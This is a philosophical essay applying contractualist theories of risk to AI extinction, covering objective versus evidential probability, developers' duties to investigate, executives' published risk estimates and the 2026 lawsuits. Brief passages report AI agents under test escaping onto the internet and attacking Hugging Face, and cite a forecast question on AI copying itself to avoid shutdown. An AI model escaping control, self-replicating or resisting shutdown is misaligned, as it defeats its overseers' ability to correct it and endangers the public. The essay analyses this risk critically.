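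The failure to converge also does not show that one side is unreasonable. Twenty-two people spent eight weeks on a question whose answer may not be known for decades, and the evidence available in 2023 may have been too limited to move a careful person far from either starting point. The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Both views may be reasonable, or one or both may be mistaken. A contractualist who wants to discount complaints only by reasonable estimates therefore cannot identify those estimates by looking at who refuses to change their mind.

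Part of the disagreement is about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and widened the question to include a large fall in population or very low human well-being, the concerned group's median estimate was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. If the sceptics are right, much of the danger would fall on people not yet born, and someone alive today would have only a weak complaint about it.

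Even so, many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. The contractualist discount, however, makes each person's complaint 25 times stronger in the second case.

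## Objective chance or evidence: which kind of probability counts

Every estimate in the surveys is a credence, a measure of how confident someone is that AI will cause a catastrophe. Steuwer thinks a credence is the wrong number to discount a complaint by unless it matches an objective chance. On this view, called objective ex ante contractualism, a complaint about a risk is weaker only if there is a real chance that the harm will not happen. If the past has already settled that someone will die, that person's complaint has its full strength, even if nobody knows who the person is. Survey answers would then matter only as evidence of the objective chance, and every respondent could be wrong about it.

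### A victim nobody can name

Steuwer's argument starts from Dust, another of Otsuka's comet cases. The government can again avert the disaster, but Bob Johnson will lose his leg if it does so. Its alternative is to release a dust cloud over California. The dust will kill exactly one of the forty million residents, a person with a particular genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that is.

On the available evidence, each named resident runs the same tiny risk as in Wheel, so an ex ante contractualist who discounts by credence will release the dust. But the dust is certain to kill one Californian. "The Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same person whatever the government does, so that person has an undiscounted objection beforehand. In Wheel, no description picks out the victim in advance this way. "The Californian whom the ball will hit" could turn out to be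 any of forty million people, and before the wheel spins, each of them is very likely to survive. Steuwer concludes that the government may spin the wheel but should take Bob Johnson's leg rather than release the dust. Otsuka would take the leg in both cases.

To explain why the difference matters, Steuwer imagines three speeches in which the US president tells the victim that other complaints were stronger and that the measure is justifiable to the victim too. The first addresses Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name, the second "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", and the third "the Californian who is going to die", whoever that turns out to be. Steuwer thinks the first two are equally good, because each addresses one particular person about that person's predicament, and a name and home town add nothing of moral importance. But if the victim depends on a roulette wheel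 that has not yet spun, the third speech addresses no one in particular. Bob Johnson could ask for whose sake he must lose his leg, and there would never be an answer, because the wheel does not spin if the government takes his leg.

Frick thinks it matters whether anyone can identify the victim. According to Rüger, Frick's 2015 article *Contractualism and Social Risk* treats all the probabilities in such cases as epistemic and argues that it makes no moral difference whether a risk is objective. Suppose that a vaccine will fully protect most of a million children but do nothing for a thousand with a certain genotype. If doctors know which children those are, Frick thinks they should instead use the vaccine that paralyses a leg. If only a very expensive test could identify them, he thinks the doctors may use the first vaccine. They can tell each child that it was very likely to help, and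 that there are fair limits to what they can spend to find out more.

Frick defends the priority of identified people with a case about a trapped miner called Jones. A company can either rescue him or spend the money cutting a hundred other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety spending would save two lives on average, but no other miner's claim is as strong as Jones's. Rüger replies that the case gives a reason to save Jones because his claim is the strongest, not because anyone knows who he is.

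Rüger also uses an example to argue against giving identification so much weight. Two vaccines are each useless for a different thousand children, and there is no record of which children they are. The doctors choose one vaccine at random, but just before using it they find a list of the children it cannot help. Switching to the other vaccine would only be a second lottery, and it would favour the children on the list over others whose names happen to be missing.

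Steuwer agrees that a gap in the records should not weaken anyone's complaint. Contractualism is about what could be justified to people under ideal conditions, and it already includes objections that nobody will ever voice. Thinking about people by name can even hide a conflict between them. Suppose a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases, and does not know who has which. Either treatment will help one patient at the other's expense, but considered by name, the two have identical prospects, so the choice looks like one gamble in both their interests.

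The objective view also handles the hostages in painted boxes better. The person in the weak box will certainly die if the villain shoots at it, whether or not the glass is painted. But the view still gives some priority to known victims. Tomi Francis objects that ex ante contractualism gives implausible priority to preventing identified over statistical harms, and Steuwer partly concedes this. If the wheel released ten balls, ten people would certainly die, but because each Californian's chance of death would be only one in four million, Steuwer would still save Bob Johnson's leg. Steuwer replies that a vaccine with the same risk would also kill about ten Californians, yet it seems permissible to use it to spare the whole state a two-month limp.

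### Doomed and luckless victims

Steuwer calls a victim doomed if the past has already settled that person's fate, and luckless if the person had a real chance of escaping. The distinction draws on the philosopher John Broome's discussion of fairness. Someone who loses a fair lottery has some ground for complaint, but someone who never had a chance of winning has more. If a prize goes to whoever has the earliest birthday in the year, people who do not know one another's birthdays may think they all have a chance, but only one of them does.

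The contrast is sharper in a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the planes would carry more bombs and too little fuel to return. The pilots who flew them would certainly die, but the other half would live, so the survival rate would double. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is an objection to dooming people.

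Steuwer changes the story to test whether the plan is horrifying only because it makes people fly when they know they will die. In the new version, all the pilots board planes after the draw, and neither they nor their commanders know which planes carry bombs. As far as anyone can tell, each pilot has an even chance of survival. Steuwer finds this just as objectionable, although a contractualist who discounts by credence may have to prefer it to the old system. The objective view might seem to allow the plan too, because the draw gives every pilot a real chance of one half. Steuwer answers with Frick's requirement that each step of a policy be justifiable when people take it. When the commanders send the planes out, the draw has already settled which half of the pilots will die.

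The case is suggestive but not decisive. Nir Eyal has proposed a different explanation, that under the new plan the commanders, not the enemy, would kill the pilots. Steuwer replies that the plan would be no better if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders failed to call the planes back. Another difficulty is that a pilot who wanted to live and did not know which plane was which would choose the new plan over the old odds.

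Steuwer gives little weight to choices that people would make only out of ignorance. A well-informed guardian of all the pilots would know that the plan is against the interests of some of them, even without knowing which. Steuwer's doctoral thesis, *One-by-One* (2020), adds that even a fully informed decision-maker would not know how an objective risk will turn out. The wish to take such a risk therefore need not come from ignorance.

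This has an awkward consequence for medicine. If a vaccine kills one person in a million through a random mutation, each recipient has a tiny complaint. If it instead kills the one person in a million with a genetic predisposition, that person has a complaint against certain death, which could rule out a vaccine for a mild disease. Steuwer accepts that the biological mechanism matters, because it determines whether any particular person is certain to die from the vaccine.

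### Whether there are objective chances to use

If the laws of physics and the distant past fix everything that happens, every future road death is already certain. Everyone who will die on the roads then has a full complaint against allowing cars. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them.

Steuwer replies that an event can be certain at one level of description and a matter of chance at another. Perhaps a coin always lands heads if someone flips it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if the force is slightly greater. But people can't choose a force that precisely. They can only choose to flip the coin, which leaves both results open. Similarly, nobody could tell who will win the next presidential election from a complete history of the world described in terms of people and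 everyday objects. Moral principles guide choices, so Steuwer uses the chances that exist at the level at which agents choose. At that level, car crashes and falling aircraft are matters of chance, so allowing people to drive or fly does not make any particular person's death certain.

Science gives this reply some support. In evolutionary theory and meteorology, scientists use laws about probabilities to explain events. Steuwer argues that these probabilities cannot merely measure human ignorance, because ignorance does not explain why ice melts.

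The reply must distinguish facts that settle someone's fate from facts too fine-grained to count. In Dust, officials cannot choose who has the genetic predisposition, any more than a gambler can choose the exact force on a coin. Yet Steuwer counts the predisposition and ignores the force. A gene is a lasting feature of a person, which may justify treating it differently, but AI is harder to place. Whether a training method produces a system that kills everyone might depend on tiny details whose effects no engineer can foresee, such as the order of the training data, which would make the method like the coin. If every system trained that way turned out alike, the method would be more like the gene.

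Another problem, which Zameska raises in discussing the ex post view, is that the same risk can look objective or merely epistemic depending on the moment one considers. Before someone spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, there is a real one-in-six chance that the bullet will end up in the firing position. Once the cylinder stops, the bullet is either there or not, and one in six describes only what people know.

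Steuwer can answer that contractualism judges an act at the time of acting. But if the cylinder has already stopped when the gunman decides whether to fire, the target's complaint has either its full strength or none, and the gunman cannot tell which. Zameska also describes a gun whose trigger works through a quantum device with a one in six chance of firing, which gives the target's complaint one-sixth of its full strength. Someone facing the two guns would probably see little difference between them.

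### Facts, beliefs and evidence

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit distinguishes three senses in which an act can be wrong. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if what the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe were true.

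Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that has passed every test, and the patient dies of an allergy that nobody could have detected. The prescription was wrong only in the fact-relative sense. If the doctor had believed, against all the evidence, that the drug was poison, prescribing it would also have been wrong in the belief-relative sense, but still not in the evidence-relative sense.

Steuwer, citing Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), holds that risk is an issue for contractualism only if contractualism uses an evidence-based standard of wrongness. Under a fact-based standard, imposing a risk is wrong if and only if it results in harm, so a gunman who pulls the trigger does nothing wrong if the chamber turns out to be empty. That standard can't guide someone who has to decide before the outcome is known.

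This makes it puzzling that Steuwer discounts by objective chance, because people often lack evidence of what the chance is. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that objective probabilities do not suit evidence-based principles for this reason. If we suppose that people in one country walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year, and that these walks lead to 365 serious accidents, then an hour's walk carries a one in a million risk if probability is frequency, even if nobody ever collected the figures. A principle meant to respect the limits of people's evidence should not depend on a number they have no evidence for.

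Burri proposes using the credence that a conscientious and statistically well-versed reasoner would have on the available evidence. Burri would not use just anyone's credence, since people with the same evidence can hold wildly different opinions, some of them ridiculous. This standard is close to what contractualists need if wrongness is evidence-relative.

Steuwer could say that Dust stays within these limits. The officials know that one Californian has the predisposition and will die, so their own evidence supports a complaint at full strength. On this reading, the objective view is that people should act on what their evidence shows about the chances. The view still needs a rule for cases where the evidence leaves the chances uncertain.

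### Ten percent confidence in certain extinction

AI may be one of those cases. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 percent credence that present methods of building AI make extinction certain, and a 90 percent credence that they make it impossible. The objective chance of extinction is then either 1 or 0. On Rüger's scale, where a healthy person loses 10 points by dying, that person's complaint against continuing has a weight of either 10 or 0. If the strongest complaint against stopping has a weight of 2, the same as a paralysed leg, people should stop if the methods are fatal and continue if they are not, but no one knows which is the case, so this does not help them decide.

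They could give the complaint its full weight just in case, but that would abandon the discount. Giving it no weight until someone proves the danger would be arbitrary. The obvious compromise is to average the two possible complaints, weighting each by its probability on the evidence:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

Simply discounting by the evidential probability gives the same result, because a tenth of 10 is 1. Steuwer says of vaccines that partial evidence about the mechanism should influence what people do, but does not discuss AI or set out this calculation.

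The agreement does not depend on the extreme chances in the example. Suppose instead that the evidence supports a 50 percent credence that the chance of extinction is 2 percent, a 30 percent credence that it is 10 percent, and a 20 percent credence that it is 30 percent. The average is 1 + 3 + 6, or 10 percent again. This follows from a principle that Bradley, in *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, calls Credence from Chance. If a reasonable person supposes that the chance of an event has a certain value, then on that supposition the person's credence in the event should have the same value. It follows that

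credence in extinction = the sum, over each possible chance *c*, of (credence that the chance is *c*) × *c*.

A contractualist who averages over the possible chances therefore gives the complaint about extinction the same weight as one who uses evidential probability from the start.

In Dust, Frick and Steuwer still disagree after averaging because they consider the victim under different descriptions. The evidence leaves open who has the predisposition, but that person dies whoever it is, so the average chance of death for "the Californian with the predisposition" is 100 percent. For Charlotte Williams, it is one in forty million. With extinction, the description makes no difference because everyone lives or dies together, as in Gas.

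| Case | Whose complaint | What the evidence leaves open | Average chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Charlotte Williams | Whether she has the predisposition | 1 in 40 million |
| Dust | The Californian with the predisposition | Only who that person is | 100 percent |
| AI example | Anyone, by any description | Whether present methods are fatal | 10 percent |

Steuwer and Frick would disagree again about a disaster that spared some people. Suppose the evidence showed that AI was certain to kill everyone in one of ten equally populous regions, and that present facts had already settled which region, but nobody could tell which it was. Steuwer would recognise full-strength complaints from the people in that region, whereas Frick would give everyone in the ten regions a tenth of a full complaint.

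Broome's point about lotteries concerns fairness between winners and losers, so it doesn't support giving extra weight to being doomed when everyone shares the risk. If present methods are fatal, they are fatal to everyone, so nobody has a chance that others lack.

The kind of probability affects whether it is worth investigating first. If there is an objective 10 percent chance of extinction that stays open until the end, no research can reveal the outcome in advance. If present methods are already either fatal or safe, research might show which, and people could complain if developers went ahead without looking. Developers might reply that the research would cost too much, as Frick's remark about the expensive test suggests, but they can reasonably spend much more when everyone's life is at stake than they could for a single vaccine.

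### Choices that people have not made yet

Present methods may not settle the outcome by themselves. Suppose they are fatal only if governments fail to intervene, and there is a 50 percent chance that governments will fail. With a 10 percent credence that the methods are dangerous in this way, the average chance of extinction falls to 5 percent, and each person's complaint is half as strong. And nobody is doomed yet, because governments could still prevent the disaster.

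Steuwer treats what governments will do as a matter of chance, like the outcome of an election. Bradley is more cautious, suggesting that there may be no definite chance that a free agent will act one way rather than another, unless there is evidence from which an ideal reasoner could form a view. If there is no definite chance that governments will intervene, there may be no definite overall chance of extinction.

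Conditional chances may exist even when the condition itself has no chance. In Bradley's example of buying shellfish, it makes sense to ask about the chance of poisoning from oysters if it is January, even if there is no such thing as the chance of its being January. A contractualist could similarly consider the chance of extinction if building continues and governments intervene, and the chance if it continues and they do not. Combining these into one complaint still requires a credence about what governments will do. A developer should be more careful about predicting its own behaviour. It decides whether to stop when warning signs appear, so it cannot treat its future restraint as luck that weakens other people's complaints.

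Conditional estimates can also reflect what an act indicates rather than what it causes. Bradley describes a climber, Alma, who must choose between a direct ascent and a longer, safer path. She is more likely to attempt the direct ascent if she is healthy, so the attempt is evidence that she will succeed, but it does not improve her health. Similarly, if people would continue building AI only after convincing safety tests, their continuing would be evidence that the systems were safe. Someone might then give a low estimate of extinction "if building continues", even though continuing does not make the systems safer. The complaint depends on how building changes the risk, given the facts as they are now.

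On Bradley's account, the chance of a future event can change as more of history becomes available as evidence. People may therefore have a weak complaint against a project when it begins and a much stronger one later, for instance after governments decide not to regulate it.

### Chance as the credence of an ideal expert

Bradley observes that two weather forecasters disagree if one puts the chance of rain at 90 percent and the other at 80 percent. They would not disagree if each were only reporting a private degree of confidence. But the chance cannot simply be a frequency either, because people also talk about the chances of events that happen only once, such as extinction.

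Bradley proposes that the chance of an event at a given time is the credence warranted by everything knowable at that time. This is the credence of an ideal reasoner who makes no mistakes and knows every fact that a physically feasible enquiry could establish. The proposal explains why people should match their credences to the chances, since this reasoner knows more and reasons better than they do.

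If Bradley is right, the objective chance in the AI example need not be 0 or 1. The ideal reasoner knows the past and present but does not know the laws of nature, or most facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. Whether present methods lead to extinction may depend on these unknown facts, so even the ideal reasoner could be unsure, and the chance might be 3 percent or 40 percent. On this account, objective chance is itself a kind of evidential probability. It is based on everything people could find out, rather than on what they have found out so far, as evidential probability normally is.

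Nobody can consult the ideal reasoner, so a contractualist has to decide whose judgment comes closest. Burri offers a more realistic model, the conscientious reasoner, who spends a lot of time on the relevant studies and sets aside poor evidence. But Burri thinks that even this reasoner often cannot honestly assign a number to the risk from a particular agent's conduct, because some relevant factors are hard to measure. Bradley allows that the ideal reasoner's credences may sometimes be imprecise too.

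Ex ante contractualism may not need to settle what probability is. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, considers cases in which saving the greater number conflicts with saving the people most at risk. John argues that the ex ante view fits common intuitions about many of these cases on any interpretation of probability, though perhaps not all of our moral intuitions. Shared extinction risk supports the idea that the interpretation matters less than it seems, since averaging over the possible objective chances gives the same discount as evidential probability. But the two discounts agree only if they start from the same view of the evidence. In the 2023 study, the typical sceptic could average over the possible chances and get 0.12 percent, while the typical concerned participant could do the same and get 20 percent.

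## The developer's estimate and the exposed person's estimate

Justification involves the party who acts and the party who might suffer for it, and either party's probability estimate could determine how much a complaint is discounted. A developer may know its AI systems better than any outsider, but it also profits from building them. The people exposed to the risk have their lives at stake, but few have studied it, and their opinions range from no concern to certainty of extinction.

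### A sincere but careless estimate

W. K. Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) begins with a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that may need repairs. He talks himself out of his doubts by reflecting that the ship has survived many voyages and that Providence will protect so many families. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him, and thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

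Suppose the owner puts the chance of sinking at 0.1 percent. The ship's age and repair record support an estimate of 5 percent, and a proper inspection would reveal rotten timbers and raise it to 60 percent. On Rüger's 10-point scale, a passenger's complaint weighs 0.01 by the owner's estimate, 0.5 by the estimate his evidence supports, and 6 by the estimate he would reach after an inspection.

The owner's estimate is the easiest to dismiss. The strength of a complaint depends on what a principle does to a person, and the owner's confidence does not improve the passengers' prospects. A principle that let owners sail whenever they felt confident would make everyone's safety depend on how strangers happened to feel, so passengers have good reason to reject it. The owner's sincerity may reduce the blame he deserves, since he did not intend to drown anyone, but it makes his act permissible only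 in Parfit's belief-relative sense.

Choosing between 5 and 60 percent is harder. A passenger who insists on 60 percent is appealing to rotten timbers that nobody has found, and an evidence-based standard of wrongness excludes undiscovered facts. But if only the owner's current evidence counts, he can keep the passengers' complaints weak by never inspecting the ship.

AI developers could benefit from the same loophole. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of the escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If that is true, the company had less evidence of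 danger than it would have had with proper monitoring. A contractualist who considered only the evidence a developer had would have to accept that poor monitoring weakens other people's complaints.

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) suggests a solution by separating an earlier failure to learn something from the harmful act that results. Philosophers disagree about whether blame for the failure carries over to the act. But a contractualist can say that the shipowner wronged the passengers by sailing without an inspection, even if he didn't know what it would have shown.

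### How much investigation a developer owes

The same method of comparing complaints can show how much a developer should investigate. Take again a method of building AI that, on the evidence, has a 10 percent chance of being fatal to everyone and is otherwise harmless. Suppose a test would raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if the method is fatal, and 10 percent of the time if it is harmless. If developers run the test and stop when there is an alarm, people die only if the method is fatal and the test misses it, which has a probability of

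0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

A healthy person's complaint about the risk falls from 1 to 0.2. Each person therefore has a complaint worth 0.8 against a principle that lets developers skip the test. That is as strong as a complaint against a 40 percent chance of a paralysed leg.

Testing burdens other people because it takes time and, in this example, has a 9 percent chance of stopping a harmless project through a false alarm. But someone would have to lose a great deal from the test for their complaint against it to weigh more than 0.8.

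A developer has to run the test before it can claim the benefit of passing. There is a 17 percent chance of an alarm, which would raise its estimate to about 47 percent, and an 83 percent chance of a pass, which would lower it to about 2.4 percent. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 10 percent, the same as the developer's current estimate. If the developer has good reason to think a pass is more likely than 83 percent, its current estimate should already reflect that reason.

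The duty to investigate gets weaker as the risk falls. If a system passes the first test, passing a second of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, would reduce each person's complaint from about 0.24 to 0.05. That gain of 0.19 is less than a quarter of the gain from the first test, so a smaller burden on someone else would be enough to outweigh it. If both tests miss the same problems, the gain is smaller still. Tests can also be dangerous. The California Attorney General blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's decision to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. People can complain about reckless testing as well as a failure to investigate.

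### What heads of AI companies have said

Some developers have the opposite problem, because their leaders have given high estimates or warned of disaster in strong terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2023 that there was a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote the remark in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which argues for a worldwide halt. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that in 2025 he gave a figure at the top of that range, a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and a 3 in 4 chance that it goes well.

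In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the belief in inevitable doom is false and self-fulfilling, and expressed deep faith in "our ability to prevail". This is consistent with a 25 percent risk, since someone who gives humanity a 75 percent chance expects it to prevail. Scribner's (2026) September round-up, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, still lists Amodei at 10 to 25 percent and puts Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, at around 20 percent.

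These numbers cover catastrophes on the scale of civilization, which could leave many survivors, so they are not probabilities of extinction. If extinction accounted for only a fifth of a 25 percent risk, the probability for a complaint about extinction would be 5 percent.

Anthropic's head of alignment science gave a more direct estimate. In a September 2026 post quoted in Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), he wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He made the statement after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

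Other leaders have given warnings without numbers. Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has written that we need to keep control of superintelligence so that it "serves rather than endangers us". Altman's remark is too old to be good evidence of what he thinks now, but he is still concerned. Ronacher (2026) notes in the blog post *P(doom)* that Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's call to slow the pace of development.

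Shendruk objects that the numbers have no data behind them and lend authority to a wild claim. Geoffrey Hinton conceded something similar in an August 2026 interview that Scribner quotes, saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". A developer might therefore say that its leader's number was never meant for calculation. But a wild guess could be too low as well as too high, and the developer would still owe people an estimate based on evidence.

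### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and want a court to bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models.

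The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the leaders' warnings against their companies. It accuses them of assigning "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, up to the death of every human being. This accusation goes somewhat further than the remarks the complaint quotes at the start, where only Amodei gives a number and his number covers more than extinction.

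Besides citing these admissions, the filing argues that the warnings are correct, that science and independent experts support them, and that AI agents are already breaking into other people's computer systems. This matters to a contractualist because, if the case depended only on what the leaders had admitted, a company could protect itself by keeping quiet or by hiring a more optimistic chief executive. Evidence that the systems are dangerous would count against a silent company too.

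### Citing someone else's lower number

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive puts the probability of extinction at 20 percent. Someone exposed to the risk objects, with a complaint worth 2 on Rüger's scale. The executive answers that the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the probability at 0.38 percent, so the complaint is worth only 0.038. This answer seems dishonest, because justifying something to people means offering them reasons you believe are good, and the executive thinks the superforecasters are wrong by a factor of about fifty. On this argument, a developer has to give complaints at least the weight that its own estimate implies.

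The argument assumes that whether a justification succeeds can depend on who offers it. Frick (2016), in *What we owe to hypocrites*, calls this the speaker-relativity of justification and examines it in connection with contractualism. In a well-known example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, a kidnapper tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that they will not get their child back unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the family could give the same advice in good faith. The kidnapper cannot use it to justify the demand, because the kidnapper is keeping the child from them.

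Cohen's example counts against a different excuse that AI developers make. Scher and colleagues report that Musk is racing to build superintelligence because he believes it would happen even without him. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent if five companies build, and 19 percent if any one of them drops out. Each company can say that it adds only one percentage point and that the complaint against it is worth 0.1. But the companies together make it true that someone else will build. The full 20 percent counts if the choice is whether they should all go on, as it is for anyone who asks a court or a government to stop them.

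Unlike the kidnapper, an executive who cites the superforecasters does nothing to make their estimate true or false. The only problem is that the executive doesn't believe it, and that seems to have no effect on how strong anyone's complaint is. Suppose two companies build identical systems with the same evidence, but one chief executive puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 1 percent. If the executives' own estimates set the discount, people would have a complaint twenty times as strong against the first company as against the second, though the two systems would be equally likely to kill them. Developers would have to stop only if they were worried about the risk.

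A doctor's private suspicion raises the same problem. Suppose clinical trials show that a drug seriously harms 0.4 percent of patients, but a doctor suspects that the real figure is 20 percent. If the suspicion comes from patients the doctor has treated, it adds evidence that the trials lack, and the weight of a patient's complaint should reflect that evidence. If the suspicion is only a mood, the complaint should still be weighted by the 0.4 percent figure. Similarly, a developer may have seen things inside its laboratory that superforecasters have not. If so, it cannot cite their estimate as if it knew no more than they do, and it owes people that information as well as caution.

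Outsiders can treat a developer's high estimate as evidence, because companies seldom exaggerate the dangers of their own products. AI companies may be an exception, because warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises how powerful it is. A high estimate from an AI company is therefore weaker evidence than a similar admission from an airline.

A high estimate also affects how we should judge the developer. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* that an agent's reasons seldom determine whether an act is permissible, though they often affect what the act means and how much blame the agent deserves. A company that thinks it is taking a 20 percent risk with everyone's life shows more disregard for people than one that sincerely and carefully concludes that the risk is tiny. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, describe hypocrites as people who have undermined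 their claim to moral authority, a kind of standing within a community. On that account, a developer that urges its rivals to be careful while racing ahead might have little standing to criticise them, even if its warnings were true.

Sincerity might still matter, because principles can refer to what agents believe. People exposed to a risk have reason to reject a principle that lets developers go ahead when their own judgment is that the danger is too great. The judgment of someone close to the work is a useful safeguard, but only if developers can't ignore it whenever they find a lower number. This supports a rule that the risk must be acceptable on both the evidence and the developer's own honest estimate. Such a rule gives companies a reason not to form or publish an estimate, so it would need to come with a duty to investigate the risk and report the results.

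A developer can also change its conduct to fit its estimate. According to Claims Journal, Florida asked a judge in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and a spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A developer that does this does not need to rely on anyone else's lower estimate while the pause lasts.

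### Complaints from frightened and unconcerned people

An exposed person's high estimate of the risk might strengthen their complaint, even if a developer's confidence cannot weaken it. Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of an AI catastrophe as high as 99.99 percent, according to Scribner, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Suppose these were probabilities of death and each man's estimate set the weight of his own complaint. On a scale where certain death counts as 10, Yampolskiy's complaint would weigh 9.999 and LeCun's effectively nothing, although the same disaster would kill them both.

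Scanlon's use of standpoints counts against this. He assesses a principle by generic reasons because it has to govern the treatment of people the agent will never meet. Someone exposed to a deadly risk has reason to want to live, and an agent can know this without knowing the person's opinions. Zameska describes standpoints as a way to cope with limited information about the actual people an act will affect. Standpoints have no importance of their own, and one that nobody occupies can be ignored.

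If standpoints only make up for missing information, Yampolskiy could argue that a developer that knows what a particular person believes should use that belief instead of a standpoint. But Zameska distinguishes whether an act is justifiable to actual people from whether anyone has persuaded them. A person who rejects a principle because of a groundless belief has not reasonably rejected it. Some philosophers want contractualism to require real dialogue with the people affected. Such dialogue would be a good way to discover evidence and burdens that a developer had missed, but it would not make a mistaken belief a good reason to reject a principle.

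Weighting complaints by personal credences would also make the theory unworkable. Among eight billion people, there is almost certainly someone who is sure that any given vaccine, bridge or telephone mast will kill them. That person's complaint would have full strength, so the most frightened person alive could veto nearly everything. Someone equally sure that AI will cure their fatal illness would have a similarly strong complaint against stopping AI development. People who have never heard of the risk, such as small children, would have no complaint, and a company could weaken other people's complaints with reassuring advertisements.

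Fear can still give someone a separate complaint. A person who is convinced that AI will kill their children may sleep badly, change careers or decide not to have more children. These are real burdens even if the belief is mistaken, and a developer can know that its work will cause them. But this complaint is about living in dread, so it should have much less weight than a complaint about near-certain death.

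### Autonomy and attitudes to risk

Personal autonomy supports giving people's own estimates more weight. A patient may refuse an operation because she thinks the anaesthetic will kill her, even if the surgeon knows that the risk is one in a hundred thousand. However, her refusal is valid because the body is hers, and it would be just as valid if she accepted the surgeon's number. Her right to refuse therefore shows who gets to decide, but little about how strong a complaint is. Such refusals are also easy to respect because they mostly affect the person who refuses. If one person's estimate decided whether AI went ahead, it would decide for everyone else too. Collective consent might avoid this, but it needs a procedure for settling disagreements.

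Autonomy gives more support to people's attitudes to risk. Two people can agree that a risk is 2 percent and still disagree about whether it is worth taking, because one of them cares more about avoiding the worst outcome. Tobey Scharding argues in *Contractualism and Risk Preferences* (2021) that contractualists who set a single threshold for acceptable risk ignore these differences, so some people could reasonably reject it. Scharding proposes working out the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks that fall below it.

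The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk shows how much such attitudes could change a complaint. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, a 98 percent chance of surviving in full health is worth 0.98 × 10, or 9.8, which leaves a complaint of 0.2. Buchak allows a person to give the better outcome less weight than its probability. A cautious person might square the probability, for example:

0.98² × 10 ≈ 9.6.

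The complaint then doubles to about 0.4. At a 20 percent risk, it rises from 2 to 3.6. Under this formula, caution can at most double a complaint, whereas replacing the sceptics' median from the 2023 study with the concerned group's median multiplies it by about 170. More extreme attitudes to risk would have a larger effect, but reasonable differences in caution probably matter much less than the disagreement over the probability.

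Averaging keeps the most cautious person from having a veto, but it fits awkwardly with contractualism because someone more cautious than average can ask why other people's boldness should weaken their personal objection. Scharding might answer that a shared rule has to be set somewhere and that an average gives everyone's attitude some influence. That answer works better for attitudes to risk than for probability estimates, because people have some authority over which risks they take but none over how likely AI is to kill them.

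### When everyone accepts a gamble for conflicting reasons

Even if everyone would accept the risk from AI by their own estimate, we may still need to decide whose estimate is right before concluding that nobody has a complaint. Welfare economists face a similar problem with the Pareto principle, according to which one option is better than another if everybody prefers it. The economist Philippe Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) that agreement can be an illusion if people agree only because their beliefs conflict.

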